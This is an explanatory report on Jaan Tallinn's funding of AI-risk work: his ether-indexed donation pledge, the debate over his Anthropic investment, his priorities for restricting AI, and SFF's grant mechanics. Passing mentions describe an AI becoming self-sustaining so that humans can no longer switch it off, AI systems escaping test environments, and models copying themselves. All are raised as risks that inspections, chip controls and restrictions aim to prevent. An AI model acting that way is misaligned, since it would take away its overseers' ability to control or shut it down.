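# Jaan Tallinn's published priorities for funding work on AI risk

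## Tallinn's money and his five-year donation pledge

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who donates mainly to reduce the risk that advanced technologies such as AI destroy humanity. He made his money as a founding engineer of Skype and then invested in technology start-ups. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a co-founder of two organisations that study such risks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* reports that he has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects. The recipients include METR and Epoch AI, which track what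 AI systems can do. Tallinn has described the main pool of this money as "ridiculously contested", so his stated priorities matter a good deal to the organisations competing for it.

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn announced in 2020 a page on his website that explains his policies as a donor and makes a concrete commitment for 2020–2024. The page also includes a statement of priorities, which sets out what he hopes to fund and what he will probably decline, and a chronological list of donations.

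Three terms recur in his writing. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future prospects. Extinction risk from AI is the narrower risk that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. An endpoint grant is Tallinn's own term for money that reaches the organisation doing the work. It excludes overheads and money still held by a regranter, a fund that collects donations and passes them on. Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises applications and recommends grants, which Tallinn and sometimes other donors then pay.

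### The pledge

Tallinn promised that his endpoint grants in each year from 2020 to 2024 would total at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the Ethereum network's cryptocurrency. In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, which made the minimum $14.4 million, and he gave $22 million. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which made the minimum $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in endpoint grants that year, plus $2.0 million for overhead and for software that supports his philanthropy.

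He published such results every spring on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, he wrote that he had given about twice the minimum for the first year, but he didn't state the ether price or the exact commitment. The 2020 price and minimum below are therefore rough inferences from that remark. The figures for the middle years come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* and *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), which he posted under the username jaan.

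| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum under the pledge | Endpoint grants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $100 (inferred) | about $2M (inferred) | $4.3M |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4M | $22M |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9M | $23M |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8M | $44M |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42M | $51M |

Over the five years, he reported donating about $144 million, compared with pledged minimums totaling about $102 million. His smallest margin was in 2022, when he exceeded the minimum by about 15 percent.

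The formula suited Tallinn, who told Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency and that converting it to cash before donating would have meant a capital gains tax bill and a smaller gift. Because the pledge was set in ether, it rose and fell roughly with his fortune, whereas a fixed dollar pledge could have become very expensive for him after a crash. The formula also used the lowest price, so a brief peak never increased what he owed.

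The same arrangement passes some of the market's risk on to grantees. The guaranteed sum depends on ether's lowest price of the year, so it can only stay the same or fall as the year goes on, and nobody knows its final size until the end of December. In the spring of 2022, Tallinn wrote that if ether held its price, the year's commitment would probably be more than SFF's grant process could handle, and that he might need to count a large separate charitable project towards it. Ether then fell as low as $993.64, and the minimum for 2022 ended at $19.9 million.

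The pledged minimum never fell from one year to the next, though, because the lowest price rose every year of the pledge. Grantees therefore did not face a long slump that cut the guarantee just as other donors with cryptocurrency were cutting back. Tallinn's actual giving did not follow the minimum closely. Between 2022 and 2023 the minimum rose by a fifth while his grants nearly doubled. An organisation could not have predicted its own funding from the price, and the pledge covered only his total giving, not grants to any one recipient.

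Grantees that take payment in cryptocurrency bear the risk more directly. Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems, received 350 ether from Tallinn in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, according to Kahn. At the approximate 2020 low in the table, the same coins would have been worth about $35,000. Faculty's accountants recorded its cryptocurrency as an intangible asset, so a large fall in price would appear in the books as a loss, but a rise would not appear.

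When the pledge ended, Tallinn did not announce a plan for spending the rest of his fortune. A reader asked whether he had an endgame for his giving, given how soon he thinks very powerful AI could arrive. He replied that he had no plan, that his timelines were quite uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on. Believing that time is short may therefore not lead a donor to make grants faster, because he may still lack good places to put the money.

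Tallinn kept giving after the pledge ended. In April 2025 he reported over $4 million in endpoint grants for the first quarter of that year and promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. For 2026, the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* names him as the funder of a main round of $14–28 million and three smaller rounds of $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The four rounds total $20–40 million. He reported $51 million for 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because he also gives outside SFF. No successor to the five-year pledge has come to light, nor has an overview of his 2025 results, which would have appeared in April or May 2026 on the pattern of earlier years. Applicants now have an estimate for each round instead of a public formula for the whole year.

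### Investing in AI to pay for AI safety

Part of the money behind these grants depends on the AI industry, whose risks the grants are meant to reduce. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, and one of its directors. Kahn traces Tallinn's worry about AI to that experience, but Tallinn's statement of priorities dates his work on the subject to 2009, before DeepMind existed. In 2021 he invested in the first funding round of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, alongside Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He has summarised his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

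Critics find Tallinn's investment in Anthropic hard to reconcile with his aims. He wrote in 2024 that the top priority should be to slow down "the extinction race", and quickly, and Anthropic is one of the companies in that race. One objection is that when someone known for worrying about AI buys shares in an AI company, engineers and other investors may take it as a sign that the company is safe to join, and the investor may find it harder to criticise the company afterwards. The other is that a new developer puts pressure on existing ones to move faster, and the safety work its investors later fund may not make up for that.

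Tallinn has answered with three points. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and venture capital firms would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had stayed out. Second, the amount he gives away rises and falls with his wealth. Third, his philanthropy is needed more if AI advances faster. Together, the last two points make his shares a hedge, because they do well and pay for a larger response if AI advances quickly, and do poorly if it advances slowly, when there is more time to respond.

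Most of the dispute is about the first point. One critic argued that Anthropic would have struggled more without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that people worried about AI could have agreed not to help start another such company. Tallinn thought the founders could have raised an equivalent sum elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, and that they had turned to investors like him because they did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy. He allowed that having "aligned" investors may have helped them recruit, but called this unclear. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares about a year later, which fits his view that other funding was available. The purchase has little bearing on recruitment, where the investors' reputation would have mattered more than their money.

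Tallinn also concedes that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory (FDT), by which he loosely means judging a policy by what would happen if everyone in a similar position followed it. One investor who abstains may change nothing if others will supply the money, although it might matter if all the investors who share his worries did the same. His first point is about the effect of his own investment, so it does not answer this version of the objection.

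The example that prompted the concession was Wei Dai, a cryptographer and writer on decision theory who had declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and safety views, or to take part personally in activities he judged to increase existential risk. He also worried that a conflict of interest might bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour. But he rejected the appeal to FDT. He said he was too confused about how such theories apply in practice, and he suspected that very few people reason alike enough for their choices to be linked in the way FDT requires. He relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. His reasons therefore do not depend on one person's refusal changing what other investors do.

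Tallinn said that the signalling problem had made him hesitate too. Around the time of the investment, he discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned of extinction from AI. He does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, though he grants that the difference may not be visible yet. The critic also suggested that he publish any misgivings about a company before investing in it, so that prospective employees could weigh them. Tallinn answered that, outside AI, he could not recall ever worrying that a start-up might do more harm than good.

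Tallinn has acknowledged a practical weakness in his hedge, which is that shares in a private company are hard to sell. Asked whether he had managed to take any profit out of Anthropic, and whether doing so might require a stock market listing, he replied that illiquidity was a big constraint on his philanthropy and that in very short timelines his policy "does not work too well". This weakens the third point of his defence, because the worlds in which AI moves fastest, where he says his money is most needed, are also those where he has the least time to turn shares into grants. He cited illiquidity again, together with cryptocurrency prices, when asked why SFF's rounds were not larger.

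Anthropic has since gone public, pricing its shares at $83 in November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*. Some insiders could sell immediately, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reported that the founders were selling $1.75 billion of stock. After a week's trading, the company was worth about $1.6 trillion, and two of its venture capital backers, Menlo and Lightspeed, held stakes of about $25 billion each, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. It is not publicly known how many shares Tallinn holds, or whether he has said or done anything about them since the listing. If he still owns them and is free to sell, the constraint he described has largely gone, and his giving could grow well beyond the totals of the pledge years.

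### What his own account can establish

Outsiders can check some of this. Ether's price history is public, so anyone can recompute the minimum for each year, and recipients can object to a false entry if the list names them. Occasionally there is also a separate record. Faculty's filings at the British business registry made the gifts to the company public and showed that Tallinn's investment firm held just under 9 percent of its shares. He was therefore donating to a business he partly owned, which a list of grants and amounts would not reveal.

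The totals depend on what Tallinn chose to count. His $22 million for 2021 included $1.9 million to organisations that regrant, and he said some of that probably did not belong in the total. Without any of it, the total is $20.1 million, still well above the minimum. His figures for 2022 and 2023 include some administrative and software costs, but his $51 million for 2024 does not. Without those costs, the 2022 and 2023 totals are $22.9 million and $43.2 million. None of these adjustments changes whether he kept the pledge.

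A larger problem in tracking Tallinn's donations is that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) list of grants omits many of them. Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear there, so adding up the list won't produce his total. For 2026, SFF also lists some grants under Tallinn and Moskovitz together, with a separate amount for each donor, such as $69,000 and $339,000 for the Center for Open Science.

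A list of Tallinn's donations can't show whether the safety work he pays for has made up for the AI development he helped to finance. When a critic asked him about this, he agreed that the question was open and added that uncertainty over whether a project helps or harms comes up repeatedly in SFF's own debates about grants.

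## What the statement says he funds and declines, and how it has changed

Tallinn has published at least two versions of his statement of priorities. In the early version, he argued for reducing existential risks in general and gave AI as an example. In a later version, he listed specific ways to restrict AI development. By 2025, he had people drafting another update.

The dates of both versions are approximate. Tallinn announced the page in 2020, and according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, SFF was referring applicants to his priorities by the August 2021 deadline. The early wording discussed here comes from a guide for applicants, into which one of SFF's evaluators copied part of it in about January 2022. Tallinn probably wrote it in 2020 or 2021, since he mentions "more than a decade" of growth in the field and dates his own work on the subject to 2009.

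In 2025, Tallinn described the later version as more than a year old, so he must have published it by 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* again gave applicants guidance from Tallinn on his priorities, but it isn't clear which version they saw.

### The early text

Tallinn wrote that the main purpose of his giving was to reduce existential risks "from advanced technologies, such as AI". That wording also covers technologies such as engineered viruses and nuclear weapons. The evaluator who copied the text called AI the most important cause, but also invited proposals on pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid strikes. Asteroids are not a technology, so the evaluator read the aim more broadly than Tallinn wrote it.

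Tallinn justified his choice with the ITN framework, which is common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Donors use it to compare causes by importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little other people are already doing).

Tallinn argued that existential risks are important "almost by definition", because as far as he knows every other charitable cause assumes that humanity will continue to exist. This explains why a catastrophe would be so bad, but it doesn't establish how likely one is or how much a grant would lower the odds. A donor who thinks the danger is tiny could therefore accept the argument and still give to hospitals.

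Tallinn thought the risks of scientific and technological progress were easier to deal with than more "diffuse" problems such as global warming, mainly because that progress is concentrated in relatively few institutions. Greenhouse gases come from almost every industry and household on Earth, whereas only a few companies train the most advanced AI systems. He also felt that his years of work on the subject gave him a comparative advantage in finding productive projects, though this reason wouldn't apply to a donor without his experience.

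Concentration also has the drawback that a few powerful institutions can be hard to influence. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, Tallinn repeated a friend's saying that the people who will decide the world's future could fit in an elevator.

On neglectedness, he wrote that existential risks still received a disproportionately small share of resources. In the 2026 interview, he gave rough figures of about $1 trillion a year for AI infrastructure, including energy, and at most $1 billion for AI safety, though he cautioned that the safety figure depends on what one counts. He was comparing safety work with AI development, while a donor using the ITN framework would normally compare it with other causes. A field that receives several hundred million dollars a year may be small next to the AI industry and still be better funded than many other charitable causes.

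Tallinn wrote that he was likely to pass on all other opportunities, especially popular ones such as education, healthcare, the arts and various social causes. He added that this was "not a vote against such causes", many of which he considers very important, but that supporting them would take some of his attention away from existential risks. A school that applied for money would therefore need to show how its teaching reduces existential risk, not just that it teaches well. Tallinn preferred projects that address such risks explicitly.

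Tallinn used global warming only as an example of a problem that is harder to make progress on. He did not include it in his list of causes to decline, and in 2026 he funded a separate SFF round on climate change. The evaluator was sceptical of climate projects instead because the cause already attracts a great deal of money. An unusually effective project that other donors had overlooked might still deserve a grant despite that objection. Tallinn's objection is to the nature of the problem, so it is harder for a single project to overcome.

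### Six ways to restrict AI

The later version includes six priorities for "restrictive efforts", meaning work to limit AI development: data-centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and a global off-switch. Participants in the 2025 debate about the list used these names without repeating Tallinn's definitions, so the explanations below rely on the ordinary meaning of each name. They leave open details such as thresholds, penalties and who would be in charge.

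Data-centre certification would require operators of large computing facilities to meet a standard. An authority could then slow AI development by refusing or withdrawing certificates. The effect would depend on the standard. For example, a rule about locks and guards would not prevent a dangerous training run (the long computation that produces a new AI model).

A speed limit on AI development could mean a limit on the computing power used to train a model, the speed at which a finished model runs, or the improvement allowed from one model to the next. Computing power would be the easiest to measure, because chips and electricity leave physical traces, but limiting it would become less useful as developers learned to get more capability from the same hardware.

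A global off-switch would let someone shut down AI systems around the world. It would presumably need the cooperation of chip makers, data-centre operators and several governments. It is mainly for emergencies, so on its own it would do little to slow development beforehand.

Liability laws would make companies pay for harm that their AI systems cause. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to test more carefully and release later. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so these laws would have to work by making companies more careful about smaller accidents.

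Labelling requirements would make companies tell the public, for instance, that AI produced an image, but would not directly limit what a company can train. Veto committees could block certain decisions, and the critic who discussed them in 2025 gave upcoming training runs as an example.

In the early text, Tallinn described a problem and left applicants to propose solutions. He later named particular policies that he wanted people to work on. The statement's category for restrictive efforts suggests that it had other categories too, so the list of policies is not evidence that he had stopped wanting to fund technical research or projects on other existential risks.

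### Why he came to favour restrictions

Tallinn was interested in coordination well before he published this list. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, the interviewer said Tallinn had spent the previous eight years on AI, other existential risks and some work on global coordination. His 2021 interview with the Future of Life Institute also covered international coordination and incentives. He expressed his doubts about relying on technical research more clearly later.

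He explained those doubts in an earlier Manifold interview, apparently from the first part of 2024. He said safety research is a "double-edged sword" because companies almost immediately use its results to make AI more capable. For example, if researchers understand a model better, its developer may be able to run it more cheaply or improve its performance. So he was leaning towards constraints built into AI systems, either in the hardware or through mathematical proofs that a planned action is safe.

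This argument favours restrictions only if safety research adds more danger, by speeding up AI companies, than it removes. Tallinn did not estimate either effect. Some safety work, such as testing whether a model can copy itself, seems less useful for building better models than research on how models work. He thought such tests were worth having, despite complaints that companies use them to look responsible.

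In the same interview, he distinguished between using AI and training it. He was somewhat reassured about its use because governments have experience regulating how people use new technologies. He was more worried about training, when a system spends months processing huge amounts of data and nobody can guarantee what happens inside it. He called experiments at the frontier of AI "completely reckless". This worry helps explain why some measures on his list deal with data centres and the pace of development, which matter before the public uses a model.

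Tallinn also suggested constraining AI chips by making them depend on a regular supply of digitally signed tokens. A secure part of each chip would check the tokens and turn off the rest of the chip if they stopped arriving. Biologists sometimes use a similar safeguard, engineering an organism to depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature so that it dies if it escapes the laboratory.

The idea resembles an off-switch, but he called it a high-level sketch and did not use it to define the off-switch on his list. It would also need a supporting policy, because a developer could avoid the constraint by buying ordinary chips unless manufacturers agreed to stop making them or governments required the new design.

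By 2026, Tallinn was emphasizing competition more. He told Manifold that AI companies were in a "cutthroat" race in which they had to release capable models quickly to attract revenue and investment. They also had a strong incentive to use their models to build better ones. He said the companies did not have much free will, which implies that persuading individual executives would achieve little while their competitors kept going.

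He gave the example of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Tallinn said the letter's organisers chose a deadline partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. The pause did not happen, which fits his view that companies will not stop voluntarily but does not show that a government could have made them stop.

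He worries more about a "self-sustaining" AI that can maintain and improve its own infrastructure without human help. He argued that people can still turn AI systems off because those systems depend on humans to keep them running. Companies save money and time by removing those humans, so he expects this safeguard to disappear unless someone counteracts the economic pressure. If he is right, restrictions have to come before AI becomes self-sustaining, and waiting for clearer evidence could be a mistake.

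Tallinn was encouraged that Anthropic had held back the general release of its powerful Mythos model. He called this the first serious counterexample to his claim that companies would not regulate themselves, and he hoped that restraint by one company would relieve the pressure on the others. But it was only one case, and it concerned the release of a finished model rather than a decision not to train one.

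He made these 2026 remarks at least two years after writing the list, so they are weaker evidence of what he was thinking at the time than the early 2024 interview, which is much closer in date. His concern that safety research also speeds up AI is therefore the better-supported explanation for the change.

### The 2025 criticism

The critic who questioned Tallinn's investment in Anthropic also thought his restrictive priorities were too soft, arguing that they put "little to no actual pressure" on AI companies to avoid reckless development. The critic considered most of the measures too complicated and said they offered companies too many loopholes and lacked broad public support and established means of enforcement. The critic acknowledged that a lot of thought had gone into the proposals and that this reading might be mistaken.

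| Measure | The critic's assessment |
|---|---|
| Liability laws | A good idea originally, but harder to pass since AI companies successfully lobbied lawmakers in Washington and California. Other states, perhaps New York, might be more willing. |
| Labelling requirements | Easy to achieve and useful for informing the public, but little pressure on companies. |
| Veto committees | A false sense of security, because companies and their allies can influence, restructure, ignore or overrule a committee. |
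| Data-centre certification, speed limits and a global off-switch | Technically neat but roundabout and mostly untested, with few ways for concerned groups to take part. |

The objection to veto committees has the most evidence behind it. The critic argued that supposedly independent boards, trusts and institutes at or around DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in the British, American and EU governments, had repeatedly failed to carry out their mandates. But these bodies had very different powers, and several could not legally stop a company from doing anything. Their failures are a good reason to distrust committees that a company sets up for itself, but weaker evidence against a committee with a veto written into law.

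The critic did see a use for citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on a policy question. Even if a government ignored such an assembly, its members and supporters would have a basis for organising afterwards.

The critic suspected that the more technical measures could even be a "hidden gift" to AI companies, which could go along with lengthy procedures and then undermine them once they were no longer useful. This is a prediction, and the critic gave no example of it happening with certification or speed limits.

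The critic suggested that Tallinn instead build on existing legal traditions and on groups already organising. Tallinn could fund coalitions to oppose the construction of very large data centres by relatively reckless companies such as Meta, and the tax exemptions for those centres. Experienced organisers had just begun this work with support from local residents, environmental groups and advocates for creative workers.

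This approach lets opponents of a data centre use planning and tax decisions that local authorities already make, instead of waiting for a new national regulator. But a company that loses one site can often build at another, and local residents may object to noise or electricity prices without caring whether the AI inside is dangerous. If lawmakers could pass a national speed limit, it would apply wherever in the country the company built.

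The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what is politically possible. Tallinn's 2026 analysis gives the critic some support. He described the US government as the most powerful of the four main players in AI, ahead of the companies, the Chinese government and the rest of the world. He also called it "deeply conflicted", because almost all of its economic and competitive advantage comes from the AI companies. A government in that position is unlikely to restrict those companies without pressure from voters, which local campaigns can help create.

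Tallinn replied that the priorities page was more than a year old and "in bad need of an update". He thanked the critic and said he had forwarded the criticism to the people drafting the new text. He did not defend the six measures individually or say that he agreed with the critic about any of them. Because other people help to write his statement, its exact wording may not always be his own.

It is unclear whether he has since published the update. In its announcement for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund again referred applicants to guidance from Tallinn on his priorities.

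A more recent sign of his priorities is a prize for starting inspections between leading AI companies. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the prize is worth $5–20 million, of which Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus up to another $5 million in matching funds. Companies would help inspect one another under independent supervision before releasing their models. The inspections would look for security problems such as leaks from a laboratory or an AI system escaping its test environment.

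These inspections could begin without a new law, so a reluctant government couldn't hold them up. But the critic's objection to veto committees also applies here, because a company could withdraw or ignore the findings unless something obliged it to cooperate.

### Reading the statement as an applicant

In the early text, Tallinn said he was "especially likely" to support work on existential risks and "likely to pass" on the rest, so a single grant to an arts project would not contradict it. SFF's evaluators are also free to support work outside his priorities. The statement is better evidence of the kinds of projects he hoped to see than of whether a given application will succeed.

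The statement also affects how applicants describe their work. An organisation that reads about data-centre certification in it may present its existing research as contributing to that goal. A rise in applications about AI policy after a new version would therefore not prove that more people were doing such work.

An old statement can mislead applicants too. Anyone who relied on the page just before Tallinn's reply in 2025 was planning around priorities he already thought needed revision. A research group may need months to hire staff and design a project, so his recent grants and interviews may be a better guide for it than the page.

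## How the money reaches grantees

Before SFF, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on existential risk, helped Tallinn make grants to organisations. In August 2019 BERI announced that it would hand this work to other teams, in a notice that Griffes (2019) reposted as *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded BERI, oversaw the hand-over, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped design its allocation method. BERI gave SFF its first funding, a grant of about $2 million from Tallinn's donations. SFF distributed $2.01 million in its first round at the end of that year, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

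SFF keeps a donor-advised fund (an account that a donor pays into and then recommends grants from) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the software and handles some payments, such as grants to businesses.

### Who can apply, and on what terms

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) fill in one form, which SFF accepts all year. The form serves as a request for both a quick speculation grant and a place in the next round. Under the 2026 rules, charities can apply from any country that the US does not consider an adversary. Companies can apply from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, and sometimes from elsewhere on stricter terms. Independent researchers need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money for them.

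By default, grantees must release the intellectual property they produce under open licences. SFF makes exceptions for work such as tamper-evident components, which reveal whether someone has interfered with a device, because publishing the design could help people defeat them. Open licences also let AI companies use the work, which is in some tension with Tallinn's worry that these companies quickly use safety research to make their systems more capable.

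### Speculation grants

An applicant needs a speculation grant to be guaranteed consideration in a round. A single Speculator, a trusted person chosen by Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), can approve the grant. The programme started in 2022 with about 20 Speculators and a combined budget of about $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025, it had about 40 Speculators and a combined budget of about $20 million, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025).

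More than 95 percent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. Most applications without one never reach evaluation, so this figure doesn't apply to all applicants. Recommenders, who evaluate the applications in a round, can add an application directly but rarely do. In 2025 the Civic AI Security Program received a recommendation of $600,000 with no speculation grant listed.

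A Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, and most organisations have the money within a month of approval. The grant works as an advance, so SFF subtracts it from the total the round recommends and recommends paying only the difference. If the grant was larger than that total, SFF recommends no further payment. The Secure AI Project, for example, had a speculation grant of $520,000 when the 2025 round recommended $383,000, so it kept the grant and received nothing more.

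After a round, SFF adjusts each Speculator's budget according to how the Recommenders value that person's grants. A simulation calculates the value of each speculation grant by comparing it with the most valuable dollar in the round. Tallinn chooses a total sum for refilling the budgets, and SFF divides it in proportion to those values. In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, which is worth $33,000 in the simulation. Tallinn's total is three times the combined value of all the speculation grants, so Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, leaving her with $249,000. She would have broken even if her grant's simulated value had been about $16,700.

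Speculators who want larger budgets therefore have a reason to back projects that the next group of Recommenders will like. They can still support an unpopular project, but they will probably have less to give away afterwards.

Five of the nine Recommenders who made their names public in 2025 were also on SFF's public list of Speculators that February. To keep people from scoring their own grants, SFF leaves out a Recommender's own valuations when it scores that person's speculation grants. But an applicant whose project the Speculators dislike may be judged by several of the same people again in the main round.

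### The S-process

SFF and the Funder (the donor whose money the round distributes, usually Tallinn) draw up a list of candidates and invite them to be Recommenders. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, and they choose which to study closely.

Each Recommender then enters a marginal value function for each applicant, which describes how much good each additional sum would do. For a small group, the first $100,000 might pay for its only researcher and the fourth $100,000 for a nicer office.

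One Recommender from a 2021 round reported entering three things into the software for each group: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the value declined in between. With a straight-line decline, the 500,000th dollar would be worth half as much as the first to a group that could use $1 million, but nothing to a group that could use only $500,000. Asking for more therefore tended to produce a larger grant, provided the Recommenders believed the group could spend the money well.

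The Recommenders vote on which topics to discuss and can revise their figures until the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, the Funder enters similar functions for the Recommenders, estimating how much good each one would do with a further sum to direct. For instance, Tallinn might trust a Recommender to direct $1 million well but doubt that they would find good uses for a third million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described an algorithm that then gives out small amounts of money on behalf of each Recommender in turn, wherever that person's function shows the most value. In this invented and much simplified example, Recommenders A and B alternate in giving out $400,000 in steps of $100,000. The numbers show how much each Recommender values successive steps of funding for three organisations.

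| Organisation | A's values | B's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 7, 4, 1.5 |
| Y | 5, 3, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 3.5, 2, 0.5 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3 | 4.5, 3, 1.5 |

A goes first and gives X $100,000, valued at 10. B gives Z $100,000, valued at 9. A then gives X a second $100,000, valued at 6, rather than giving Y a first $100,000, valued at 5. B gives Z a second $100,000, also valued at 6. X and Z end up with $200,000 each, and Y gets nothing.

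If the algorithm followed the average values instead, it would pick X first (7), then Z (4.5), X again (4) and Y (3.5). X would get $200,000, and Y and Z would get $100,000 each. Y does better because both Recommenders see some value in it, while Z does worse because A sees none.

Turn-taking therefore favours organisations with one strong supporter. This helps unusual projects, which a committee looking for agreement might drop. But one Recommender's mistake can also be enough to fund a bad project, and having more Recommenders makes it more likely that at least one will badly overrate something. Even if A thought Z was harmful, A's turns would not stop B from funding it.

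Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly disendorse it. At least two did so in 2025 for Ovelle Bio, a company that still received a $667,000 recommendation, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

SFF also used a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" in that round, a simulated participant that uses the average of everyone's functions and so favors applicants the Recommenders agree on. It directed about a tenth of the money. FAR AI, a safety research group, received $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. A zero from a real or simulated Recommender doesn't necessarily mean a low opinion. In the example, B sees some value in X but gives it nothing because B values both steps to Z more.

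Finally, the Funder can adjust the amounts. Tallinn can also make grants that the S-process did not endorse, and some recommended grants may never happen if they are too difficult to arrange.

### Where the priorities statement enters

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says Tallinn's priorities play a "guiding role" in the Recommenders' work, although Recommenders sometimes fund projects outside them. Speculators weigh the priorities alongside SFF's mission and their own reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the first Speculators, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he had $200,000 to direct to charities "in any way I see fit", though his choices would ideally have something to do with the survival and flourishing of civilisation.

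The statement doesn't bind any of these people, but Tallinn helps choose the Recommenders and Speculators, decides how much to trust each Recommender, and can change the final amounts. Applicants need support from the people he helped choose even if their work fits the statement perfectly, and they can succeed with work outside it if one of those people is enthusiastic enough.

### The three tracks

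The main round has three groups of Recommenders. In 2026, six Recommenders served on the Main Track, which covers SFF's aims in general, and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, the Freedom Track's objectives include protecting free speech, privacy and the right of separate territories to regulate technology in their own way. The Fairness Track's objectives include resisting monopolies in advanced AI and giving most of the world's population more say over the technology.

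Applicants can flag their work for either smaller track or both, but Recommenders from all three tracks can evaluate every application that has a speculation grant. In 2025, Recommenders funded a great deal of work outside their own tracks. The three Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with SFF's estimate of $2–4 million for their track. Applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million. The Fairness Track Recommenders directed $1.8 million, slightly less than SFF had estimated. SFF's estimate for a track is therefore a poor guide to how much its Recommenders will direct, or to how much will go to work on its theme.

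### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants have been able to ask for some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which they receive only if they raise money from other donors. They choose the deadline and the matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 of Tallinn's money for each outside dollar. In return, the algorithm boosts their evaluation to account for the outside money they would have to raise.

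The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received a recommendation of $1,607,000 in 2025, of which $1,392,000 was a matching pledge. The remaining $215,000 equalled the speculation grant that SFF had already awarded, so all of the additional money was conditional. MIRI chose a one-to-one matching rate and had until the end of the year to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere. If it succeeded, it would have almost $3 million in total. If it raised only half of the $1,392,000, it would lose $696,000 of the pledge.

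A lower matching rate makes a pledge harder to collect. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of $0.25 for each dollar from other donors, so it needed about $2.8 million from them to collect its $696,000 pledge. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose $3 and needed only $90,000 to collect $270,000. Most of the 29 organisations with pledges chose $1.

SFF hopes the pledges will make grantees less dependent on a single donor. The pledges probably help organisations that already have supporters more than new or obscure ones, which find it harder to raise outside money. Some outside donors might also have given anyway, in which case the pledges attract less new money than the total raised.

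### Other routes to Tallinn's money

The Initiative Committee, which SFF set up in 2024, looks for projects itself and does not take applications. It consists of Tallinn, Critch, Eric Rogstad (another SFF adviser) and two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. Outsiders can write to an address that SFF describes as unresponsive by default, but SFF recommends applying to the S-process instead.

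The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee lists 28 gifts and grants for 2024, totalling about $16.6 million, compared with $19.86 million from that year's main S-process round. The largest was $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Four others, totalling $900,000, paid for prototypes of hardware that could enforce limits on AI chips, an approach Tallinn favours. Tallinn wrote the committee's objectives with Critch and takes part in its discussions, so its grants probably reflect his views more closely than S-process grants do.

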